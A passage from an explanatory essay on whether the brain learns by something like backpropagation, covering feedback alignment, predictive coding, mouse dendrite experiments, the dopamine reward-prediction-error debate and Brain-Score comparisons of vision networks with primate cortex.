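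More surprisingly, the angle shrinks as the network learns. The single chain shows why when its feedback weight is −1.5, which has the wrong sign. At first w₁ falls when it should rise, and after six updates the output has dropped to −2.3. By then w₁ and the hidden activity are negative. Because w₂ changes in proportion to the hidden activity, it falls too. After nine updates w₂ has become negative, matching the sign of the feedback weight, which has stayed fixed throughout. After ten the output is 2.02.

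On a standard test of handwritten digits, a network trained by feedback alignment misread 2.1 per cent of the digits and one trained by backpropagation misread 2.4 per cent. When Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half of the forward and feedback connections from the feedback alignment network, its error was still only 2.4 per cent. A larger network, with three hidden layers of 1,500 noisy on-off units, misread 1.8 per cent, even though its forward and backward signals ran at the same time.

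Reading digits is an easy task, however, and *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that feedback alignment gets worse as networks get deeper. Networks do better when each backward connection has the same sign as the corresponding forward one, whatever its strength. According to Etter, they can then in some cases approach the accuracy of backpropagation on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. The anatomical objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 1989, because it ruled out exact copies of the forward weights, which learning turns out not to need.

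### Letting activity carry the error

Feedback alignment keeps the teaching signal separate from the activity of the neuron it teaches, but the two interact in predictive coding networks, which grew out of theories like Rao and Ballard's. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) showed how such a network could come close to backpropagation using only information available at each synapse.

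The network has value units, which hold the current activity, and error units, which hold the difference between that activity and what the previous layer predicts. For learning, one fixes the input and sets the output to its target. The hidden activity then settles wherever it makes an "energy" as small as possible. This is the same idea as Hopfield's energy, but with a different formula. For the chain it is

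E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(2 − w₂h)²

The hidden activity moves from 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. That gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for w₁ and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for w₂, and neither calculation uses the strength of the other synapse.

Backpropagation would change w₁ four times as much as w₂, but here the ratio is about 2.2. Moving the output only slightly towards the target, from 1 to 1.01, gives changes of 0.004 and 0.001, a ratio of four. A predictive coding network thus approximates backpropagation when feedback barely changes the network's activity.

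Weight transport is still a problem, because the output's error has to reach the hidden unit multiplied by w₂. One possible solution uses the fact that the forward and backward connections join the same pair of units, so both could change by the same amount at each update. If all weights also decay a little each time, any initial difference between the two fades. With a decay of 10 per cent per update, a forward weight of 2 and a backward weight of 1.5 would differ by only about 0.06 after 20 updates. This requires the two synapses to follow matching rules, and nobody has shown that pairs of cortical synapses do.

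In *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, Whittington and Bogacz (2019) compared several models of this type, all of which use feedback connections and simple local rules. A year later, Lillicrap, Hinton and three co-authors proposed a more general hypothesis in the review *Backpropagation and the brain*. They suggested that feedback connections nudge the activity of neurons, and that synapses learn from the resulting difference in activity. In the chain, that difference is the 0.4 by which the hidden activity moved. They expected the result to approximate backpropagation and didn't claim that the cortex runs the engineers' exact procedure.

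*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2026) turned the hypothesis into a detailed circuit model with separate error neurons. Its simulated network learns continuously, without alternating between forward and backward phases. A single setting controls how strongly feedback affects activity. Strengthening the feedback shifts the network from learning much as it would by backpropagation to learning from targets.

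Target propagation is an older alternative that gives each layer a target, the activity it ought to have had, instead of an error. In the chain, an output of 2 would need a hidden activity of 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the hidden unit should rise by 0.5. Target propagation divides by w₂, whereas backpropagation multiplies by it. To divide, a network has to learn backward connections that undo the forward ones, and early versions worked poorly because the learned connections did this imperfectly. Etter describes later versions that correct for this and classify images almost as well as backpropagation.

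### Changing the activity before the weights

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, think theorists have been wrong to try to approximate backpropagation. Earlier researchers knew that the activity in networks like these shifts before the weights change, but they treated the shift as an unwanted side effect and kept it tiny to bring the result closer to backpropagation. Song and colleagues let the activity settle fully and found that the network often learned better. They call this prospective configuration, because the network first takes up the activity it should have after learning, then adjusts its weights to make that activity last.

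In one example, a bear has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

In a small example network, the sight of the river drives one hidden unit, which drives a unit for sound and another for smell, and every weight equals 1. If the sound is missing but the smell is present, backpropagation weakens both the connection to sound and the shared connection from sight to the hidden unit. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.64, but it also lowers the expected smell from 1, which was correct, to 0.8. In prospective configuration, the hidden activity settles at two-thirds before the weights change. The smell is then higher than the hidden unit predicts, so the connection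 to smell gets stronger and makes up for most of the loss from the weaker shared connection. With a learning rate of 0.5, chosen to give about the same fall in sound, the expected sound is 0.65 and the expected smell is 0.93.

Song and colleagues found similar advantages in larger simulations. A 15-layer network learned to classify images faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, and the gap grew with depth. Prospective configuration also did better when the network had to learn from one example at a time, learn two tasks in turn or adapt to changing labels. Animals face all these conditions, whereas engineers usually avoid them by averaging over large batches of examples.

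It also fitted some puzzling data from people. In one experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it one way if the background was blue and the other way if it was red. Later they sometimes felt the "blue" push against a red background. This changed how they moved on the next blue trial, which should not have happened if they had linked each push only with the colour on the screen. The change was larger than after a trial with a blue background and the push reversed. In Song and colleagues' network, the push activates a hidden unit that stands for the blue context, so the network learns about blue without seeing it. Backpropagation leaves that unit's connections unchanged.

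This is decent evidence that feedback changes how people understand the situation before they learn from it, but weaker evidence about synapses, because other researchers had already explained the results with more abstract theories.

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work at the scale of today's leading AI systems. The hardest images Song and colleagues tried were from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and letting the activity settle takes a lot of extra computation. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (August 2026) concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation in scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. But fit with existing hardware is little evidence about how the brain learns, because a computer has to simulate the settling step by step, while a physical circuit settles on its own.

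### Looking for teaching signals in mice

Neuroscientists applied the name "backpropagation" to neurons well before there was good evidence that the brain uses the algorithm. In 1997 Mu-ming Poo's team at the University of California, San Diego, studied a network of three neurons from the hippocampus. When they weakened a synapse at a neuron's output, the weakening spread back to its input synapse. "We purposely called this phenomenon back propagation," Poo said in a release carried by Newswise (1997), because the team thought it might be part of how brains carried out the algorithm. But a spreading change in synaptic strength isn't an error signal. The name is also easily confused with "back-propagating action potentials", the physiologists' term for spikes that travel from the cell body back into the dendrites, which need not have anything to do with errors.

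Later theorists looked to the shape of the cortex's pyramidal neurons. These cells receive signals from the senses mostly on dendrites near the cell body, and feedback from other areas mostly on a tuft at the far end of a long apical dendrite. The tuft could therefore receive a teaching signal while the rest of the cell processes sensory signals. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, a simulation study from 2017, tested whether this kind of learning comes to resemble backpropagation. In a version described by *Local processors*, a review from October 2026, the error is the mismatch between what arrives at the tuft and what arrives near the cell body.

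If so, synapses on different parts of a neuron ought to behave differently. In April 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in *Science* that they do, after imaging single synapses in the motor cortex while mice learned. On apical dendrites, a synapse tended to strengthen if it had been active together with its neighbours. On basal dendrites, near the cell body, strengthening depended on whether the synapse had been active when the neuron itself fired. Komiyama said in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that this "fundamentally changes" how researchers understand credit assignment. The result counts against any theory in which every synapse follows the same rule. But the team didn't measure errors, so the result can't show whether either rule uses them.

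Errors are hard to measure because nobody knows what most neurons contribute to a task. An experimenter can watch a neuron change as someone learns the piano and still not know whether it should have become more active or less. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by deciding themselves what the neurons contributed. MIT, where they work, announced that the study had appeared in *Nature* on 25 February 2026.

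Researchers picked eight or ten neurons in each of six mice and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. A mouse that turned the pattern to the target angle within 28 seconds got sugar water. Over two weeks the mice improved, mainly by reducing activity in the neurons that turned the pattern away.

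Each day Francioni and colleagues compared activity near the cell body with activity further up the apical dendrite. The two usually rise together, so the researchers calculated the dendritic response they would expect from each response at the cell body and subtracted it from the one they measured. If they expected 10 and measured 13, the remainder was +3. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the remainders were higher in the helpful neurons and lower in the unhelpful ones, and when it was moving away the reverse was true. A signal broadcast to all neurons would have pushed the remainders of both groups in the same direction. The opposite shifts appeared in all six mice, and also when the team compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

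In a second set of mice, the team used light to switch on inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The group-specific signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn properly, so learning the task depends on the dendrites or on something else the light disturbed. The light also made the neurons less active in general. The team recalibrated the task to allow for this, but the light still affected more than the teaching signals.

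The signals are also small and noisy. A program using the remainders could tell whether a trial was about to succeed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The signals followed the *change* in the error, which doesn't match textbook backpropagation. If the pattern goes from 60 degrees off target to 45, a backpropagated signal would reflect the remaining 45 degrees, whereas the dendrites' signals would reflect the improvement of 15. Francioni and colleagues think target propagation might also fit their results. They don't yet know where the signals come from or whether the signals change synapses.

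*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural task and found evidence against the idea that dendritic tufts signal errors as such. The researchers trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a tone, then moved both spouts to the right, so that a mouse aiming for the right spout often hit the left one. After 54 per cent of these mistakes the mouse licked again towards the right spout, and after the rest it gave up or licked the wrong side. A signal of error should have appeared in both cases, but the tufts responded strongly only when the mouse corrected itself. That response peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick reached the spout, too late to have caused the correction.

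Such a signal could still be useful for learning, since it comes just after the animal has found out what works. It could equally have some other role in correcting movements. Scheib and colleagues did not interfere with the tufts to test either possibility. They also could not match a dendrite to its own cell, because they imaged dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days. They studied a different part of the cortex from Francioni and colleagues, so both results may be right.

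Unlike those two teams, Daie, Aitken and colleagues measured connections between neurons (*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, 2026). In their task, a single neuron in the motor cortex moved a water spout towards the mouse, and the mice improved within 40 trials. Before and after learning, the researchers used light to activate 100 small groups of neurons one at a time and recorded how the neighbouring cells responded. Pairs of cells whose activity became more alike during the task also tended to become more strongly connected. The correlation was only about 0.06, but with some 82,000 pairs it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

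Daie and colleagues had expected the strengthened connections to come from neurons active at the same time as the chosen neuron, just before the reward. Instead, they found the clearest changes among neurons active before the trial. In an artificial network they had trained on the same task by backpropagation, most of the changes were in synapses leading to the chosen neuron. This mismatch is evidence against that network as a model of the mouse, though another network trained in the same way might match the mouse better. In the mouse, the neurons active before the trial may change because they have the most influence on later activity, which would be credit assignment in the full sense, or they may be a type of cell that changes easily.

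### A phantom or a question

The critics can point to real damage. For years theorists judged models of the brain by how closely they matched backpropagation, and if Song and colleagues are right, they suppressed the models' most useful feature to get a closer match. The looser claim that the brain *approximates* backpropagation can also mean little more than that learning reduces error. Any small change in the weights that reduces the error lies within 90 degrees of the change backpropagation would make, so a loose enough definition of approximation includes every such change.

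Backpropagation needs a measure of error, and Francioni and colleagues supplied one when they connected the neurons to the screen. Their results suggest that the cortex can produce signals suited to individual neurons when an experimenter has defined success, but they don't show that a mouse exploring a field is reducing any single error. Brette raises much the same doubt about optimization.

Even so, asking whether the brain learns by backpropagation has been useful to neuroscience. Theorists had to state exactly what information a synapse would need, and the weight transport problem was an objection specific enough to test in simulations. They also had to distinguish a single broadcast signal from a different signal for each neuron, and the mouse experiments could have supported either. The brain very probably doesn't use literal backpropagation, with exact copies of the weights and separate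 phases. Some form of neuron-specific teaching signal now looks likely in at least one part of the mouse cortex, though the evidence comes from few animals and one unusual task.

The remaining theories make different predictions that the same method might test. In the chain, when the output is too low by 1, backpropagation sends the hidden unit a signal of 2, while target propagation sets the unit's target 0.5 above its current value. Doubling w₂ to 4 doubles the backpropagation signal to 4 but halves the increase set by target propagation to 0.25. In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter decides how far a given amount of activity turns the pattern. If the experimenter doubled that effect for all the chosen neurons and let the mouse get used to it, the teaching signals for the same error should be stronger under backpropagation and weaker under target propagation.

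## Dopamine and the reward prediction error

The mouse experiments on backpropagation tested for teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. Neuroscientists have much better evidence for a simpler signal that goes out to many neurons at once. Small groups of cells in the midbrain release dopamine across large parts of the brain. Since the 1990s the leading theory has been that their brief bursts of firing signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. The theory's formula comes from Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning. This is the strongest example in support of the view that brain science needs ideas from engineering.

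### The error, trial by trial

In temporal-difference learning, the value V of a moment is the total reward the learner expects from then on. The error at time t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

where r is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is thus the reward, plus the discounted value of the next moment, minus the value of the present one. The learner then changes V(t) by the error times a learning rate.

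Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a reward of 1 always follows it. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. No cue precedes the light, so take the value of waiting for it as zero. The error when the light comes on is then the light's value, and the error when the reward arrives is 1 minus that value.

| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error at the reward |
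|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After full learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After full learning, reward withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If dopamine neurons signal this error, they should fire in a burst when a reward comes unexpectedly. With training, the burst should move to the light. If the reward then doesn't come, firing should drop below its usual rate at the moment the reward was due.

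### Juice and a light

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys matched all three predictions. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped at the time the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, and there was nothing at that moment for the neurons to respond to.

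When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons responded to it again. Their firing dropped at the usual time only when the juice was late. Hollerman and Schultz published these experiments in full in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998).

The dopamine recordings are strong evidence for the reward prediction error because one short formula accounts for a burst of firing, its move to an earlier event and a pause at the moment an expected reward fails to arrive. A neuron that merely responded to pleasant things would not pause then. The match between the formula and the recordings is also a clear case of the convergence Gershman recommends.

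But Schultz and colleagues listed several ways in which the match was incomplete. Each kind of response appeared in only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons. Novel stimuli also activated the neurons for a few presentations, even without reward. A single number broadcast to the whole brain doesn't specify which reward was better than expected, so an animal relying on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. To reproduce the well-timed pause, they had to divide the time after the light into many small steps, each with its own adjustable weight. They admitted that "virtually nothing is known" about how a brain might represent time in this way. That assumption later became central to the dispute.

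### Switching the neurons on and off

A match between the reward prediction error formula and recordings of dopamine neurons doesn't show that the brain uses the signal to learn. To test that, experimenters had to change the signal and see whether learning changed.

In a well-known effect called blocking, a rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. In the formula, the tone already has a value of 1, so the food produces an error of zero and the rat has nothing to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues used a technique called optogenetics to make rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to laser light. They then stimulated the neurons when the expected reward arrived, creating an error where the formula predicts none, and the rats learned about the added cue. Other researchers found that briefly silencing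 dopamine neurons could act like a missing reward. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) reviews a series of such results that support the theory.

Stimulating dopamine neurons has limited effects, and the limits are consistent with dopamine being a teaching signal. Weixing Pan, in Joshua Dudman's laboratory, found that stimulation at the time of reward could make animals seek the reward. The same stimulation did not have this effect when it replaced a cue, and the animals did not learn to use it as a cue.

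The same technique also showed that dopamine drives learning that the formula does not cover. An animal can learn that one neutral event follows another when neither brings a reward. Every value is then zero, so the error should be zero. Yet silencing dopamine neurons between the two events prevented this learning, and stimulating them restored it where blocking had prevented it. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward. Animals normally learn about such a cue, but they did not when the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue. The researchers concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal and not a signal of value. On that reading, the brain learns from prediction errors but predicts much more than the single number in the formula.

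### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

While neuroscientists were testing the original formula, engineers were improving on it. An ordinary temporal-difference learner predicts the average reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, which became popular in AI from 2017, a program learns many predictions that together describe the range of possible rewards. This at least doubled the performance of some systems.

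The program needs only one change to do this. Suppose that a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A learner that treats positive and negative errors alike settles on a prediction of 0.5. If another learner gives positive errors three times as much weight, its prediction keeps rising until

3 × (1 − V) = V

which gives V = 0.75. A third learner that does the opposite settles at 0.25. If a reward of 0.6 now arrives, the optimist's error is −0.15 and the pessimist's is +0.35. The same reward disappoints one and pleases the other.

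Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in the brain. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and they used recordings that Harvard neuroscientists had already made from mice. In one experiment, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. Dopamine neurons switched from reduced to increased firing at different drop sizes. If they had all compared each drop with the average, they would have switched at the same size. A drop of 5 microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 of the 40 neurons and lowered that of 10. A neuron's switching point in a random half of the data predicted its switching point in the other half (correlation 0.58), so the differences weren't just noise.

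In the other experiment, odours signalled to five other mice that the chance of water was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Of the 31 neurons, ten gave significantly optimistic responses to the 50 per cent odour, as though the chance were closer to 90 per cent, and nine gave significantly pessimistic ones. Chance alone would produce about three such responses in total.

The theory also predicted that neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should switch at larger drops. This was a more demanding test than finding varied neurons, which alone would be weak evidence because neurons vary in many ways. The prediction held, even among the neurons of a single mouse. Dabney and colleagues also roughly reconstructed the range of drop sizes from the switching points and slopes. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported similar diversity in single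 neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, though the theory did not account for all of it.

None of this shows that mice use the extra information. Dabney and colleagues proposed testing this causally by stimulating only optimistic or only pessimistic neurons to see whether the animals' expectations shifted.

### Learning by looking back

The most direct challenge came from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. In their theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn what causes it. They call the model ANCCR, pronounced "anchor".

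Looking back can give a very different answer from looking ahead. Suppose a mouse has heard 100 tones and received 10 rewards, each just after a tone. Only 10 per cent of the tones led to a reward, but a tone preceded 100 per cent of the rewards. The mouse can turn the backward figure into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Here that gives 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. A mouse that remembers what precedes rewards therefore only needs to search its memory when a reward occurs, instead of making a new prediction at every sound.

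According to Jeong and colleagues, earlier experiments, including those on blocking, had tested the standard theory only where ANCCR predicts the same results. They devised 11 tests for which the two theories predict different results, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, where support for the standard theory was strongest.

In the simplest test, which used no cue, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random intervals averaging 12 seconds. The first drops should have been the most surprising, so the prediction error should have been largest at the start and then declined a little. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the increase is unlikely to reflect their discovering that they liked sugar.

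In other tests, the mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone. When the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds, dopamine did not dip three seconds after the tone, though it did dip in a separate experiment when the reward was omitted. When the researchers stopped giving rewards altogether, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone continued to evoke dopamine long afterwards.

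Another test examined how the error moves from reward to cue. If the delay in the earlier worked example included one intermediate moment, the errors at the light, that moment and the reward would be 0, 0 and 1 on the first trial, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the second, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on the third. The error would move backwards through the delay. Jeong and colleagues saw the response to the cue grow without a backward shift, although Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual one earlier that year.

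All 11 results favoured ANCCR over the standard version of temporal-difference learning. But the temporal-difference formula doesn't specify which moments count as separate states, so theorists who divide time differently get different predictions. Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every possible division, and complained that this freedom made the theory "currently unfalsifiable". The complaint is fair as long as theorists choose the states after seeing the data, but it is weaker if they can fix the states in advance or show how an animal would learn them.

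### The replies

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), from Naoshige Uchida's and Samuel Gershman's laboratories at Harvard, answered with an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that one odour led to water 75 per cent of the time, then doubled the number of rewards by adding water between the trials with this odour. One group got the extra water without warning, and another got it after a new odour.

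Exactly half the rewards now followed the original odour in both groups, so simply counting back from rewards to that odour gives the same result. But the mice that got water without warning licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell considerably. In the group with the new odour, licking did not change significantly and the dopamine response fell by less.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this if waiting between trials has value. If the odour is worth 0.75, it produces a prediction error of 0.75 when waiting is worth nothing, but only 0.45 when unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.3. Mice in the other group could learn that water came only after an odour, so waiting stayed less valuable for them.

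The 1997 version of the theory did not share this success. It assigns no value to the time between trials, so it predicts no difference between the groups. A version that timed the whole gap perfectly also failed, because it predicts a similar fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues partly answered the criticism that the theory can be adjusted to fit any result. They trained recurrent networks with temporal-difference errors, and the networks developed states similar to those in the best model they had built by hand. A commentary in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the results reaffirmed the prediction-error theory.

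Not all the evidence supported that conclusion. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, had also given rats unearned rewards, and a causal model fit their results better than a standard reinforcement-learning model. In February 2026 Namboodiri's laboratory reported, in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a result about the speed of learning. The researchers paired a tone with sugar water about every minute for one group of mice and about every ten minutes for another. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half in total, so the extra pairings did not make the first group learn sooner.

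The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Burke and colleagues checked that the effect didn't come from fewer rewards per day or more time in the apparatus without rewards. The rule held for gaps of 30 seconds to ten minutes but failed at an hour, when mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

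In the worked example, the learning rate is 0.5 whether trials are a minute or a day apart. The formula allows the rate to depend on the gap but doesn't require it. Burke and colleagues tried a rate that did, and the model still fitted less well than ANCCR. In ANCCR, the rate has to depend on the gap because the model must count tones, rewards and their pairings over the same stretch of past time.

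A month earlier, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) had reported perhaps the most striking evidence for learning by looking back, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. Some mice then heard A repeatedly without reward. They stopped licking, but when rewards returned they relearned within a few trials, so they had evidently kept the memory. Other mice heard A without reward while still getting rewards after B. These mice relearned A much more slowly, and 40 per cent never did.

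A defender of the standard theory can say that the first group treated the unrewarded trials as a different situation, leaving the old memory intact. So Jeong and colleagues gave a third group five days of unrewarded A before any days of rewarded B. If this explanation were right, later rewards without A should not have affected the old memory, but they still slowed relearning about A. In a separate experiment, suppressing dopamine during such rewards protected the memory.

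The dispute is unresolved. The simplest theory, in which each pairing of cue and reward produces one error and a fixed amount of learning, is very probably wrong. Temporal-difference learning with better-chosen states still explains the Harvard results, and ANCCR explains the San Francisco ones. Each laboratory's experiments favour its own model, so it would help if both ran the same experiments and wrote down their predictions beforehand. The two models are also more alike than the papers' titles suggest, since ANCCR includes prediction errors about how often events occur.

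### Movement and action

Both theories are mainly about learning, but dopamine also affects an animal's immediate behavior. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original theory "probably too simple" and discuss why dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, why it responds to sensory and motor features, and why it influences the choice of actions.

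In 2019, for example, Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. On the way to the reward, different groups of neurons responded to different things, including the mouse's position and speed. When the reward came, the neurons responded more uniformly, much as the standard theory predicts. Recording only at the moment of reward would have missed most of this variety.

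Dopamine ramps are also part of the dispute over learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, another paper from the ANCCR programme, reported that ramps appeared only when the gaps between trials were short and a changing tone showed how close the reward was. The ANCCR model had predicted this, though defenders of prediction errors had earlier used ramps as evidence for their own theory.

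The clearest recent evidence on dopamine's role in action comes from defenders of the standard theory. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Qian and colleagues' data in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. On the last day of initial training, when the mice knew the task well, they licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response to the odour (the correlation averaged 0.33 across 14 mice). In the usual account, by contrast, dopamine can change licking only later, by changing what the mouse expects.

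Some third factor could have caused both the dopamine and the licking, such as how clearly a mouse smelled the odour on a given trial. So Hennig and colleagues looked for peaks of dopamine between trials, when there was no odour. Licking increased in the quarter of a second after a peak. This is better evidence that dopamine drives licking directly, but it is still a correlation, and the effect disappeared in the mice whose extra rewards came with a new odour. Hennig and colleagues also modelled earlier optogenetic experiments and concluded that the prediction error probably affects licking both immediately and through learning.

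### Did success make researchers slow?

A theory that works so well could lead researchers to overlook whatever it leaves out, and the best evidence that this happened concerns the differences between dopamine neurons. According to Dabney and colleagues, relevant data had been "hiding in plain sight". Several research teams had noticed that the neurons differed in how strongly they responded to positive and negative errors, but treated this as incidental, as measurement error or as a problem for the theory. One early paper mentioned the differences only in a footnote. Researchers also usually averaged over neurons, which hides the difference between optimistic and pessimistic ones. The experiment with seven drop sizes had appeared in a 2016 paper called *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*. Uchida, who co-wrote that paper, later helped to find the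 differences.

An older theory borrowed from AI seems to have led neuroscientists to overlook these differences, but the newer theory that revealed them also came from AI. Neuroscientists who had avoided engineering altogether would have had no particular reason to compare each neuron's slope with its switching point.

The experiment with random drops of sugar water is weaker evidence of neglect, though suggestive. Its design is very simple, and researchers had been able to measure fast changes in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens for about 20 years. Perhaps nobody tried it sooner because the answer seemed obvious. Someone may also have tried it and taken the growing response for a quirk of untrained animals, but there is no good record of experiments people didn't run or didn't publish.

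The evidence is weaker still for novelty and movement. Schultz and colleagues reported the response to novel stimuli in 1997. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) made novelty its main subject and extended this observation, finding that dopamine responses to neutral cues shrank to nothing as the cues became familiar. Neurologists had known since the 1960s that people with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and have trouble moving. Schultz and colleagues even proposed in their 1997 paper that dopamine might influence the choice of actions directly as well as through learning. Any later researchers who treated dopamine purely as a teaching signal were using a narrower theory than the one Schultz and colleagues had borrowed.

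Neuroscientists did not accept the borrowed theory uncritically at first, either. Read Montague, who helped develop it, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected the first paper on the monkey data seven times before it appeared in 1996. After the theory was accepted, its precision helped its critics. The growing response to sugar counts against the theory only because the formula specifically predicts that the response should shrink.

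## Whether a network that predicts brain activity explains the brain

For most of the brain, researchers have no formula as short as the one for dopamine. For the visual system, they have artificial neural networks with millions of weights that predict how neurons will respond to a photograph. These predictions provide much of the support for the deep-learning framework for neuroscience. But a network can predict a neuron's responses well for several reasons, only some of which relate to how the brain works.

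### Measuring predictivity

An experimenter shows a monkey a set of photographs, records a neuron's response to each, and runs the same photographs through a network. The predicted response is a weighted sum of the activities u of the network's units:

r = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b

The researcher chooses the weights that best fit the responses to some of the photographs, then uses them to predict the responses to the rest. These weights are separate from the network's own, which usually come from training it to name objects, without any brain data. Testing on new photographs is essential because a weighted sum of 1,000 units can usually reproduce the responses to 500 photographs exactly, even if the units are random.

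*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes how Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, scored networks on how well they predicted brain activity. Monkeys looked at 2,560 images for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which helps to recognize objects, and 88 in V4, an earlier visual area. The researchers fitted the weights for each site on 90 per cent of the images and tested them on the other 10 per cent, then repeated this ten times, dividing the images differently each time. A network's score for an area was the median correlation between predicted and actual responses.

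No network can predict the part of a neuron's response that varies randomly between showings of the same image. Researchers therefore compare a network's score with a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the best score possible. If 80 per cent of the variance in a neuron's responses is repeatable and a network predicts 40 per cent of the total variance, it has predicted half of what it could. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) compares ways of estimating this ceiling, since a poor estimate can make a network look better or worse than it is.

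### Scores since 2014

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared many candidate networks and found that those better at categorizing objects also better predicted the responses of IT neurons. They then built a network that categorized objects very well. Its top layer explained just under half of the explainable variance in IT responses, and the layer below it best predicted V4 responses. They designed the network without neural data, so the result suggested that a brain and a machine with the same task develop similar features.

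Standard networks do not clearly score much higher today than in 2014. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, put the variance explained by high-scoring networks at about 50 per cent, although different recordings and corrections make a direct comparison unreliable. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that larger networks kept getting closer to primates' behaviour, while their match to neurons levelled off. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reported a decline in the match to IT.

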